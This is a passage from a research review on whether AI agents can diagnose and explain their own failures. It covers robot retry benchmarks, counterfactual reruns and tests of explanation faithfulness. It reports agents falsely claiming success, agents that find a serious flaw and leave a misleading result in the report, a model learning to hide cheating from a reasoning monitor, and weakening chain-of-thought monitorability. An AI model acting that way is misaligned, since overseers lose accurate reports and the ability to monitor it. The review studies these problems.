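A model that reads another agent's transcript can judge only what the transcript contains. An agent that has just failed can also try again, and what it changes is evidence of what it thinks went wrong. Early methods had agents criticize their own work. In Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, an agent writes a critique of its failed attempt and keeps it in memory for the next one. *DoVer* adapted two similar methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, which criticize the final answer and then try to improve it. Neither rescued any of 26 failed runs, because the mistakes often occurred many steps before the final answer.

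### Forty tasks with a hidden cause

LEAF, by Xie and colleagues, is the most direct test of agents on their own failures. It consists of 40 simulated robot tasks with hidden traps. In one, a thin card has a weight inside one end and tips off its shelf if the robot slides that end out first. In another, the robot has to stack four boxes, one of which is an empty carton that collapses under the others. Six longer tasks combine three such traps.

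Xie and colleagues made three versions of each task, 120 in all, and tested each version with two scripted programs. The program that knew the hidden cause completed the task, while an ordinary program that did not know it failed. So every task can be completed, but not knowing the cause is enough to make a program fail.

The agent controls a robot arm and sees the scene through two cameras. It learns only whether it succeeded, and only after it declares the task finished or runs out of budget. It has up to three attempts. In 34 of the tasks, the scene returns to its starting state between attempts, but the hidden cause remains.

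GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.0% of the 120 versions on the first attempt and in 86.7% within three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 47.5% to 82.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 26.7% to 54.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, from 7.5% to 24.2%. In 87% of GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt successes and 68% of Opus 5.5's, the agent had made an error and corrected it before receiving a verdict.

The two leading models' success at repairing a failure depended on its cause. When the arm missed its target by a constant distance or an object was impossible to grasp from above, they succeeded on the first attempt 75% to 100% of the time. The rate was only 20% for misleading shapes, such as a transparent lid, and 33% for hidden physical properties, such as an off-centre weight.

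### Separating diagnosis from execution

Xie and colleagues tested four levels of feedback and found that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could make most repairs once they knew the cause. They chose eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties. They gave fresh agents the records of the same model's failed first attempts and allowed one retry. Each level included all the feedback from the previous levels.

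| Feedback | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Measured error, such as the distance from the target | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A fix that works in the simulator | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Within each column, only the information changes, while the model, the failed attempts, the robot and the tools stay the same. The description of the cause contains no instructions. For the box with the transparent lid, the model is told that a cube released over the box stops on the lid, but not what to do about it. If Opus 5.5 had mainly lacked skill with the arm, this sentence would have helped little. The experiment is a version of the counterfactual test in which the researchers supply the true belief.

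Opus 5.5 did slightly worse when it also received the fix, succeeding in 25 of 30 retries instead of 28. Xie and colleagues think that agents followed the prescribed movements too rigidly when something shifted along the way, but a difference this small may be chance. The experiment covers only 14 to 18 failures per model, all on tasks where the cause is hard to see, so it does not show that diagnosis is the bottleneck in every kind of failure.

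### What agents blamed instead

In 51% of the attempts where GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 missed the hidden cause, they blamed a slip in the robot's motion and adjusted its speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they mistook the anomaly for a normal part of the scene. In both cases, their next plan still relied on the false belief.

The agents' later attempts show how persistent these beliefs were. Four models made 36 attempts at the task with the transparent lid, and none removed the lid. After the weighted card fell off the shelf, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the same end out again in 10 of 11 retries. After the empty carton collapsed, it collapsed again on the next attempt in 15 of 17 cases. But agents that knew the cause succeeded in all nine retries with the card and all four with the carton.

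One of Opus 5.5's retries shows how an agent can have the evidence and still misread it. The agent knew only that the first attempt had failed. It told the gripper to lower a cube to a height of 4.5 centimetres, but the gripper stopped at 6.1. The agent concluded that it had grazed the wall of the box, moved the cube inwards and tried again. The gripper stopped at 6.1 again, although the wall should no longer have been in the way. Stopping twice at the same height suggested a flat surface, which the agent took to be the floor of the box.

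Another Opus 5.5 agent, which knew about the lid, began with an experiment. It closed the empty gripper and lowered it slowly over the box until it stopped, again at 6.1 centimetres. Then it pushed the lid off and put the cubes inside. The first agent could have made the same measurement, but it had never considered that the box might be covered. In model-based diagnosis terms, the assumption that the box was open was not among its suspects.

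This also explains many false reports of success. On the lid task and another where clear end caps make a phone longer than it looks, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed an anomaly and explained it away. The agent had looked at the scene after the final release in only 14% of the false claims.

However, more checking helped little. When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to verify every goal before finishing, its success on these tasks rose from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when they told it the cause of the failure. Checking can fail because an agent that believes the box is open can mistake a cube on the lid for a cube in the box.

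### Learning from an attempt or just trying again

An agent may succeed on its third attempt because it has learned something or because it was lucky. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the retries with fresh agents that knew nothing of the earlier attempts. On the tasks that reset, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 45% on the first attempt to 62% within three attempts without memory, and to 86% with it. Opus 5.5's rose from 44% to 58% without memory and to 79% with it. So about 40% of each model's improvement would have happened without memory.

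Recovery also depended on the kind of memory agents had. Opus 5.5 had failed 57 of these first attempts. Within two more attempts, agents without memory recovered 14 of them, and agents that saw the earlier camera images recovered 22. Agents that also saw the robot's replies, including its measured positions, recovered 29. The images alone would not have shown the height at which a gripper stalled. Agents that kept the full history, including their own commands and reasoning, recovered 36.

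If memory improves an agent's performance, that doesn't prove the agent found the cause of its failure. An agent that remembers that turning a key clockwise didn't work can try anticlockwise without knowing why clockwise failed. Elimination works well if there are only two options, but it would take a long time to reach an explanation such as an invisible lid.

### Does a correct diagnosis prevent the next mistake?

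*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this link with 1,821 recorded runs of text games, household tasks, shopping and travel planning. The recordings came from many agents, so a model was usually not examining its own failure. The model had to say whether the run contained a failure worth addressing, which steps were at fault, and what had gone wrong in those steps. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both older and weaker than the leading models in LEAF, answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time. But they got all three right in fewer than 30% of runs, and the most common mistake was a wrong diagnosis.

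In a second experiment, an agent studied one recorded failure and then up to nine recordings without that kind of failure. It then took over another run just before a similar mistake was possible. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases if their reflection had been fully correct, and in 37.3% otherwise.

Figures from Huang and colleagues imply that agents that found the faulty step but misdiagnosed the mistake avoided it only about 21% of the time. Agents that had missed the failure or the step avoided it 39.6% of the time. Learning the wrong lesson from the right step may be worse than learning none, although differences in task difficulty could explain part of the gap.

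Reflexion's written critiques made little difference in this experiment. With Qwen3-32B, they raised the rate of avoiding the mistake by less than 7 percentage points on each task where they helped. In web shopping, agents using Reflexion did 4 points worse than agents with no memory of earlier runs.

### Problems that agents notice but leave alone

An agent can also diagnose a problem correctly and then do nothing about it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, audited 800 runs in which agents carried out a research project from the first idea to a written report. At the end of each run, the agent reviewed its own work. In 660 of the 800 analyses (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw and then reported its conclusion unchanged.

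In one run, an agent reported that a simple statistical model beat a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would use. But the neural network had barely learned anything, so almost any working model would have beaten it. The agent recognized this in its review and called its main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison, which would have taken one line of code. It did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

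Unlike the LEAF agents, which could usually have made the repair but didn't know the cause, this agent knew the cause and did not make the repair. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in these systems requires the report to change after a review. A developer could add such a requirement, for example by rejecting a report until the agent has corrected either the result or the claim.

The 82.5% comes from an AI judge that read the code, data and logs as well as the reports. On 50 runs, its labels agreed well with human experts' labels (a kappa of 0.75 across all types of failure). The label behind the 82.5% belongs to a group that Fei and colleagues consider less certain than the rest. The agents also had limited time and text, which may have prevented some corrections.

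### Changing the suspected cause

An agent can test its diagnosis by changing only the suspected cause and running again from the same point. If several causes are possible, the agent should first make the change whose result would best distinguish between them.

*DoVer* automates this for teams with a coordinating agent. In its main experiments, GPT-4o both ran the teams and diagnosed their failures, so the method comes fairly close to self-diagnosis. It works as follows:

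1. It divides the failed run into trials, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each trial, it names a suspected mistake and the reason for suspecting it.
3. It rewrites the plan or an instruction to correct that mistake.
4. It restores the team's state at that point, inserts the change, and lets the team continue. It does this three times.

The table shows the verdicts on three sets of questions that required web browsing and the use of files.

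| Verdict | Result of the three reruns | AssistantBench | GAIA, all levels | GAIA, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least two succeed | 15% | 16% | 35% |
| Partly confirmed | At most one succeeds, but at least two follow the change and make clear progress | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Ruled out | At most one succeeds, and at least two follow the change without clear progress | 14% | 21% | 24% |
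| Inconclusive | Anything else | 67% | 58% | 29% |

In one case, GPT-4o suspected that a browsing agent had failed because it couldn't find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. On the rerun, the agent followed a new instruction to open the file but still failed, so *DoVer* ruled out the suspected cause. A failed rerun is evidence against a diagnosis only if the agent carried out the change. Even then, *DoVer* may rule out a real cause if another cause was enough to produce the failure on its own.

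Most tests on the harder questions were inconclusive, often because the agents could not follow the new instruction. One instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and moved down a single page. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, *DoVer* could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

### Keeping the cause and changing the task

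*ProbeAgent* does the opposite. It keeps the suspected cause and changes the surroundings to see whether the error comes back. The courier could similarly drive a new route that includes leg A but avoids leg B and route 1. If that journey also took three minutes longer than expected, leg A would be a more likely cause than a detour on route 1.

Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. *ProbeAgent* has a language model record what the agent failed to do, when, under what condition, and what would have corrected it. *ProbeAgent* then builds new tasks that share the condition, such as querying a database and saving the answer in a different format. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a language model judges whether the agent repeats the error.

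*ProbeAgent* classifies an error as part of the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs. Fair tasks were hard to build. In 1,451 rounds of construction, the checks rejected 987 candidates, often because an agent could have passed without doing the intended work.

The researchers collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software, and grouped them into kinds of error with 536 descriptions. In a separate count of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached the testing stage:

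| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks | 20 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It never recurred | 48 |
| There were fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

An explanation that fits one failure often fails to predict another. The explanation could still be correct if the agent's false belief was about one particular file. A recurring error doesn't confirm the explanation either. *ProbeAgent* does not run matching tasks without the suspected condition, so it can't rule out that the agent would make the same error there too.

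### Was it the decision or the gripper?

With robots, a good decision can also fail through bad luck, such as when the gripper slips. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to distinguish bad luck from bad decisions, and trains a robot's planning model on the results. After a failure, a larger language model called the coach picks out an early decision that may have been wrong and proposes either a replacement or an action to recover from its effects. The simulator returns to the point where the proposed action would occur, carries it out, and lets the planning model continue.

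Other attempts from the same state face the same random disturbances, which makes the comparison fairer. For each state, the program scores an action by the share of its continuations that complete the current stage of the task. It adds the highest-scoring action to the training data if at least one continuation succeeded.

The coach made an average of 3,114 proposals in each round of data collection. Reruns confirmed only 54.54% of them, even though the coach could see the full current goal and rules, which an agent diagnosing itself would not see. Some of the proposals that failed may have combined a correct diagnosis with a poor remedy.

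Testing the proposed diagnoses made a large difference to the trained model. Bernat and colleagues measured how often it recovered from injected errors such as failed grasps. It recovered 26.25% of the time after training on tested proposals, 5.00% after training on plausible but untested ones, and 1.66% without a coach.

### Reruns that succeed by luck

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to measure how much of a rerun's success is luck. They asked 13 recent models to diagnose 62 failed runs by smaller models, which had been handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. Each model named one step and one replacement action. The program restored the shop to the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action. The score is

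repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

Replacement actions from Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, succeeded 55.8% of the time. The original actions at the same steps succeeded about 4.5% of the time, so Grok 4.7 scored 51.3 points. But when the program repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time without any diagnosis. Canale and Soulis had already excluded failures from which the agent often recovered after an early restart.

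This matters for *DoVer*, which confirms a cause if at least two of three reruns succeed. If an unchanged rerun had a 27.7% chance of success, at least two of three would succeed by luck 19% of the time, which is more than the share of causes that *DoVer* confirmed on its two harder sets. But Canale and Soulis cite a dataset by Luan and colleagues in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.90% of failures. At that rate, at least two of three would succeed by luck about 1.4% of the time. *DoVer*'s rule does not compare the changed reruns with unchanged ones, so its verdicts cannot show which rate applies.

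A rerun must also start from the same state to be a fair test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) write in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that several existing methods, including *DoVer*, rerun agents from saved points, but that none of the papers on these methods reports measuring how exactly those points were restored.

### Actions that no one can undo

All these experiments depend on returning to an earlier state. A simulated shop can reverse a refund, but a real one may not be able to recover the money. Other resets are possible but can be laborious, such as when someone has to put every object back in front of a robot.

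Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures during a run. A supervising model saw each refund, cancellation, email or stock change before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the finished run and 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them.

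An agent can sometimes avoid a reset by testing a belief before relying on it. In LEAF-Lite, a set of instructions for agents, Xie and colleagues ask for small, reversible tests before any action that would be hard to undo. If a movement stops short or an object moves unexpectedly, the agent should assume one of its beliefs about the scene is wrong and check it. After a failed attempt, it must write down what happened and change at least one important choice, not just the speed or force.

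With these instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%, but its first-attempt success rate rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%. LEAF-Lite also includes an instruction to recheck completed parts of the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much the small tests contributed. Xie and colleagues based the rules on failures in LEAF and tested them on the same tasks, so the benefit may be smaller on other tasks.

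The computation needed for testing is another limit, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out for reruns of full tasks. In *ProbeAgent*'s replay tests, agents read an average of 112,000 to 3.49 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run, depending on the model and software. Half of *ProbeAgent*'s 239 explanations were not tested within the budget. An agent with several suspected beliefs, each needing several reruns and a placebo, would soon have to choose which to leave untested too.

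### Fixes that leave the cause alone

A change can make a failed run succeed without correcting the belief that caused the failure. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries but then sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models proposed a better email at that step, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one with its original email. Replacing the email usually fixed the run, but it does not show why the agent left something out.

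The same problem affects *DoVer*, because a rewritten instruction can contain useful advice besides the intended correction. Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing only one action and removing comments that might pass advice to the agent. But they credit a model for a repair that works, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. A working repair also doesn't show that the cause an agent names is the one that drove its behaviour. Testing whether the repair had corrected anything in the agent would require giving the agent another customer's claim and letting it write the email itself.

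## Are agents' explanations of their own failures faithful?

An agent may identify the true cause of its failure by reading its log afterwards, as an outside observer could. Its explanation is then correct but may not be faithful. An explanation can also sound plausible without being correct or faithful.

Take the courier that never added up the legs and just repeated its last promise of 13 minutes. A warning that leg A was slow would still have made it allow more time. Leg A takes nine minutes by day but only six at night, which is when the customer drives it. The courier might explain the late parcel in any of these ways:

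| Explanation | Correct | Plausible to the customer | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I added up the legs, but leg A takes nine minutes." | Yes | No | No |
| "I added up the legs, but there was an accident on leg B." | No | Yes | No |
| "I repeated my last promise. The parcel was on time and your clock is fast." | No | No | Yes |

A developer who trusts the first explanation will correct the time for leg A, which is worth doing. But the courier will keep repeating old promises, so it will be late on other routes.

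People also give unfaithful explanations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a 1977 study in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they preferred one item to another, and people gave plausible reasons that did not match how they had chosen. Psychologists call this confabulation. It differs from lying because the speaker believes the explanation, so an honest agent can still give an unfaithful one.

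### Planting an influence

One way to test an explanation is to influence a model's answer and see whether the model mentions the influence:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with something added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. If the model now chooses B, check whether its explanation mentions the professor.

Because models answer partly at random, researchers have to repeat this over many questions to show that the remark made a difference. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that written reasoning could sound convincing while omitting an influence that had changed the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues found similar omissions in 2025, when they gave models hints. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites both studies, along with a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that a model may learn to conceal cheating if developers penalize it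 whenever a monitor sees signs of cheating in its reasoning.

This test works only on models that can be swayed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that better models are harder to sway, which leaves fewer unfaithful explanations to detect. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. A model can also pass by mentioning the professor while leaving out other things that influenced its answer.

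### Altering the reasoning

Researchers can also let the model reason in writing, delete or alter a step, and have it continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the model probably did not rely on the text. For example, suppose the courier writes "6 + 6 = 12" and promises 13 minutes. If someone changes the sum to "9 + 6 = 15" and the courier still promises 13 minutes, the sum was not its reason. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how much written reasoning determines the answers that follow it.

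*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four models in which written reasoning could mislead a reader even when the models needed it to reach their answers. (A chain of thought, or CoT, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Misleading reasoning is therefore not limited to justifications written after a model has settled on an answer. The courier might likewise need its written sum to reach a figure, yet leave out why it chose that route.

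### Predicting new behaviour

Mayne and colleagues assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the courier says it adds up the legs and allows one extra minute, an observer will expect it to promise 19 minutes for a route with three six-minute legs. If it says it repeats its last promise, the observer will expect 13 minutes. The courier's next promise shows which explanation was better.

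The full test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it may judge whether a patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers pick a similar question, such as one about a patient who differs only in age.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the new question. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
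4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each guess was right.

The measure is the normalized simulatability gain,

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means the explanations make prediction perfect, and a negative NSG means they make it less accurate.

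These tests can produce different results for the same models. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. After training, their reasoning was mostly less useful for predicting their answers, but they mentioned planted influences about as often as before. A shorter text can still mention a planted influence while leaving out much of how the model weighs the evidence.

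### Evidence that explanations carry information

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. The questions came from seven datasets covering subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

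The researchers also had other models explain the same answers, choosing models that had answered the question the same way. In the result most relevant to self-diagnosis, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider cannot infer from their answers. But a model may just favour the same considerations when it explains as when it decides, so the result does not show that it can inspect how it reached a particular answer.

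Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5% to 15% of questions, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicts that principle.

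Such failures seldom looked like attempts to hide prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant information. If this is also true of agents, their explanations may be least reliable about the beliefs that mattered most to their plans.

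### Ratings that follow the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether agents' reports about themselves change when only the surrounding wording changes. Four models had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time. With every action, the agent rated how unpleasant it found its situation, from 1 to 7. It could also call a tool described as clearing its internal state and returning it to normal. The tool only returned a reassuring message.

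After the agents used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to succeeding. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the soothing tool and did not change after a neutrally worded one. The tool's description alone produced the effect. Two of the four models still showed the effect when Szeider told them to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

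Szeider allows that the soothing words may instead change something inside the model, which the rating then faithfully reflects. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. But they describe a state rather than explain a failure, and an agent could report feeling calmer and still correctly identify why the program rejected its data.

### Confessing a bias

A self-critical explanation can sound like evidence of insight. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three students' answers to an exam question about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and most models attributed it to an adult. Lee then told the models the correct ages and asked them to explain their guesses.

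DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate of the six when given the texts without further context, matching 23% correctly with an average reported confidence of 88%. Random guessing would match 33%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and mentioned stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations.

The difference is only partly due to some models making more mistakes. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4, at 25%, but mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations. Models evidently also differ in how readily they criticize themselves, regardless of how good their judgement is.

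DeepSeek V4's confessions may still have been accurate. It probably did rely on stereotypes, and it had no chance to improve, because every session started from scratch. It also had the right answers before it explained its guesses, so it could have identified the bias as any reader could. Lee's results show that a fluent confession is weak evidence of good judgement, but they cover only three short texts, and Lee counted words without checking whether each explanation was faithful.

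### Explaining away another system's mistakes

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), language models explained the actions of a separate program that estimated demand for electricity in Germany and adjusted generation to match. For each model, the researchers picked 20 cases in which the program had moved generation in the wrong direction, although it had a better option. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases (80%), and Gemini did so in 19 (95%). The models cited correct figures but presented the mistakes as caution or as sensible use of a forecast.

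These percentages are weak evidence of how current agents explain themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and all three models were explaining decisions they had not made. Raval and colleagues asked the models why the program had chosen the action, which implied that it had a good reason, and told them not to focus on the mathematics. They did not try a neutral question. The experiment does show that a request for reasons can easily produce a defence, and a developer who asks an agent "Why did you do that?" makes a similar request.

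In another test, they corrupted the program's demand readings by 600 megawatts for ten hours. This shifted its estimate by up to 490 megawatts, about 1% of demand. None of the 30 explanations from that period mentioned anything unusual. The error may have been too small to notice, since the program was normally wrong by about 400 megawatts and each explanation covered only one hour. But the explanations accurately reported the program's false estimate. An agent can likewise give a faithful account of a false belief without realizing it is false.

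### Explanations that cause the next failure

An agent's explanation can also become one of its beliefs. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied the notes that Reflexion agents keep about their failures. The agents used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to do simulated household tasks. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced notes, at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle.

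One agent was told at the start of every attempt to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but it wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave. The notes described the wrong task, but reading the first one led the agent to pursue that task in its later attempts. The notes may therefore have been faithful accounts of what it was trying to do.

With their notes wiped before each attempt, agents solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. Those two had previously taken seven and eight attempts. The other 14 remained unsolved within ten attempts, so false notes were not the only problem. Dixit and colleagues also replaced the agent's diagnosis with a program that extracted failed actions from the log. After that, 86% of notes mentioned the right object, which is a weak test of a diagnosis, and agents solved three tasks. With a slightly newer model, GPT-4o-mini, every note mentioned the right object,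 but the agent still solved only two tasks.

### Are the tests themselves valid?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argued that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves. They doubt that such explanations are faithful in the first place, because a model generates them in the same way as its answers and has no separate information about how it reached those answers. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. But they think the usual tests, which alter a question and compare the answers, cannot settle the matter, for these reasons:

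- A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- A tiny change in wording, such as a missing comma, can change the answer. Two questions that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model.
- Removing words does not remove what the model already knows. A model may go on judging whether a review is positive after researchers have deleted every word that expresses an opinion. Edited text can also look unnatural and make the model behave oddly.

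The prediction test that Mayne and colleagues published five months earlier addresses some of these objections. Its similar questions describe other cases from real datasets, so nobody has to delete words or write unnatural text. It also judges explanations by average prediction accuracy over thousands of questions. Random changes in a model's answers make prediction harder both with and without the explanation, so they should not create a false gain. Self-explanations also helped more than outsiders' explanations, which is evidence that models have some information about themselves.

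The objection about similar questions remains. If a trivial difference in wording makes a model reason differently, a faithful explanation of its first answer may not predict its second. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention testing explanations by such predictions only in a footnote, and set it aside because they think it rests on the same concepts of faithfulness and plausibility.

They also propose judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions. A doctor could evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, without assuming that it describes how the model reached its conclusion. A developer could likewise treat an agent's diagnosis as a claim and test the cause it names. But Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a way to measure faithfulness.

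### Reasoning that models don't write down

An honest log can still omit the reasoning behind a failure. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

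Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also increase its control over what it writes in its reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect indicators of how easily people can monitor a model.

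A belief's absence from the log is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not use it. The courier can add 6 and 6 without writing anything down. The log would then contain the promise of 13 minutes, but not the sum or the belief about leg A. If the agent later gives the missing reason, nobody can check it against the log.

However, a model that can do a calculation silently may still write it down. The mathematics results measure what models can do without writing out their steps, so they do not show how often agents leave out the beliefs that cause their failures.

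### What the evidence covers

Most of these experiments do not test whether an acting agent explains its own failure faithfully.

| Study | What the models explained or reported | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Their own answers to single questions | Whether explanations help predict other answers |
| Lee | Their own guesses about three writers | Whether self-criticism goes with accuracy |
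| Szeider | Their own state while acting on an impossible task | Whether ratings follow a tool's wording |
| Raval and colleagues | Another program's actions | Whether explanations point out errors |
| Dixit and colleagues | Their own failures as acting agents | Whether explanations are correct |

The evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from single answers, many of which were presumably right. Explaining a failed run may be harder, because the agent may have formed the false belief many steps earlier and may still hold it. In LEAF, for example, agents often blamed a gripper slip when they had misunderstood the scene. These diagnoses were wrong, but could have been faithful reports of what the agents believed.

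### Planting a false belief

The most direct test would be to plant a false belief in an agent, let it fail, and ask it why. A brief search found no published experiment that does this, though some come close. Raval and colleagues gave a program a false belief, but a different system wrote the explanations. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) studies agents' false memories through their internal representations, without having them generate answers. In the simulated island experiment, Cloos and colleagues erased an agent's false note about stacking blocks, and its towers grew taller. This suggests the note had been limiting the agent, but a full test would also need the agent's own explanation of the failure.

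The courier can show how the rest might work. Its memory contains two notes. One gives six minutes for leg A, which is false, since the leg takes nine. The other records that it promised the last customer 13 minutes. The experiment would run like this:

1. Many copies of the courier each promise a time for route 1, without writing out their reasoning.
2. The researchers change one note at a time and rerun each version several times, to find out which note the promise depends on.
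3. With the original notes, the courier drives the route, arrives late, and explains why it promised 13 minutes.
4. A different model of similar ability reads the same log and answers the same question.

The table shows the promises one would expect in step 2, if the courier allows one minute more than the journey time it calculates.

| Change to the memory | Courier that adds up the legs | Courier that repeats its last promise |
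|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Leg A takes 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| The last promise was 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |

The researchers replace one false note about leg A with another because the truth could distort the result. A note that leg A takes nine minutes might stand out enough to make a courier that normally repeats old promises add up the legs instead. Its promise would then change, even though the original note had not influenced it.

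An explanation is faithful here if it names the note the promise depended on. The outside model sees both notes but no reasoning, so it can do little better than guess. The courier has some access to its own reasons if it names the right note much more often than the outside model does, but if it does no better, its explanation is only an interpretation of the log.

The experiment needs both couriers that add up the legs and couriers that don't. If the researchers tested only the first kind, a courier that always claims to have added up the legs would seem perfectly faithful. The experiment also needs failures that the notes didn't cause, such as delays from a road that closes at random after the courier sets off. If the courier blames its notes for those delays too, it is giving a stock answer. Because agents act partly at random, the reruns can show only which note usually determined the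 promise. The courier may have used the other note in any one run.

The same runs could test explanations against the other two standards. The agent should say that the time for leg A was wrong. If the courier timed only the whole route, the agent should add that a detour would explain the delay equally well.

Developers who only want to know where a decision went wrong don't need the agent's explanation. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses controlled questions and variations of the input to test whether the model read the available evidence correctly when making a single decision. For example, a developer could ask a copy of the courier how long leg A takes, then change the note and see whether the promise of 13 minutes changes.

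## Do models hold information about a mistake that their answers leave out?

A model may name the wrong step even when its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, contain information about which step was faulty. Zheng and colleagues located faulty steps much more accurately from small models' activations than by asking the same models. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The experiment shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the models know which step was wrong.

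### How a linear probe finds the faulty step

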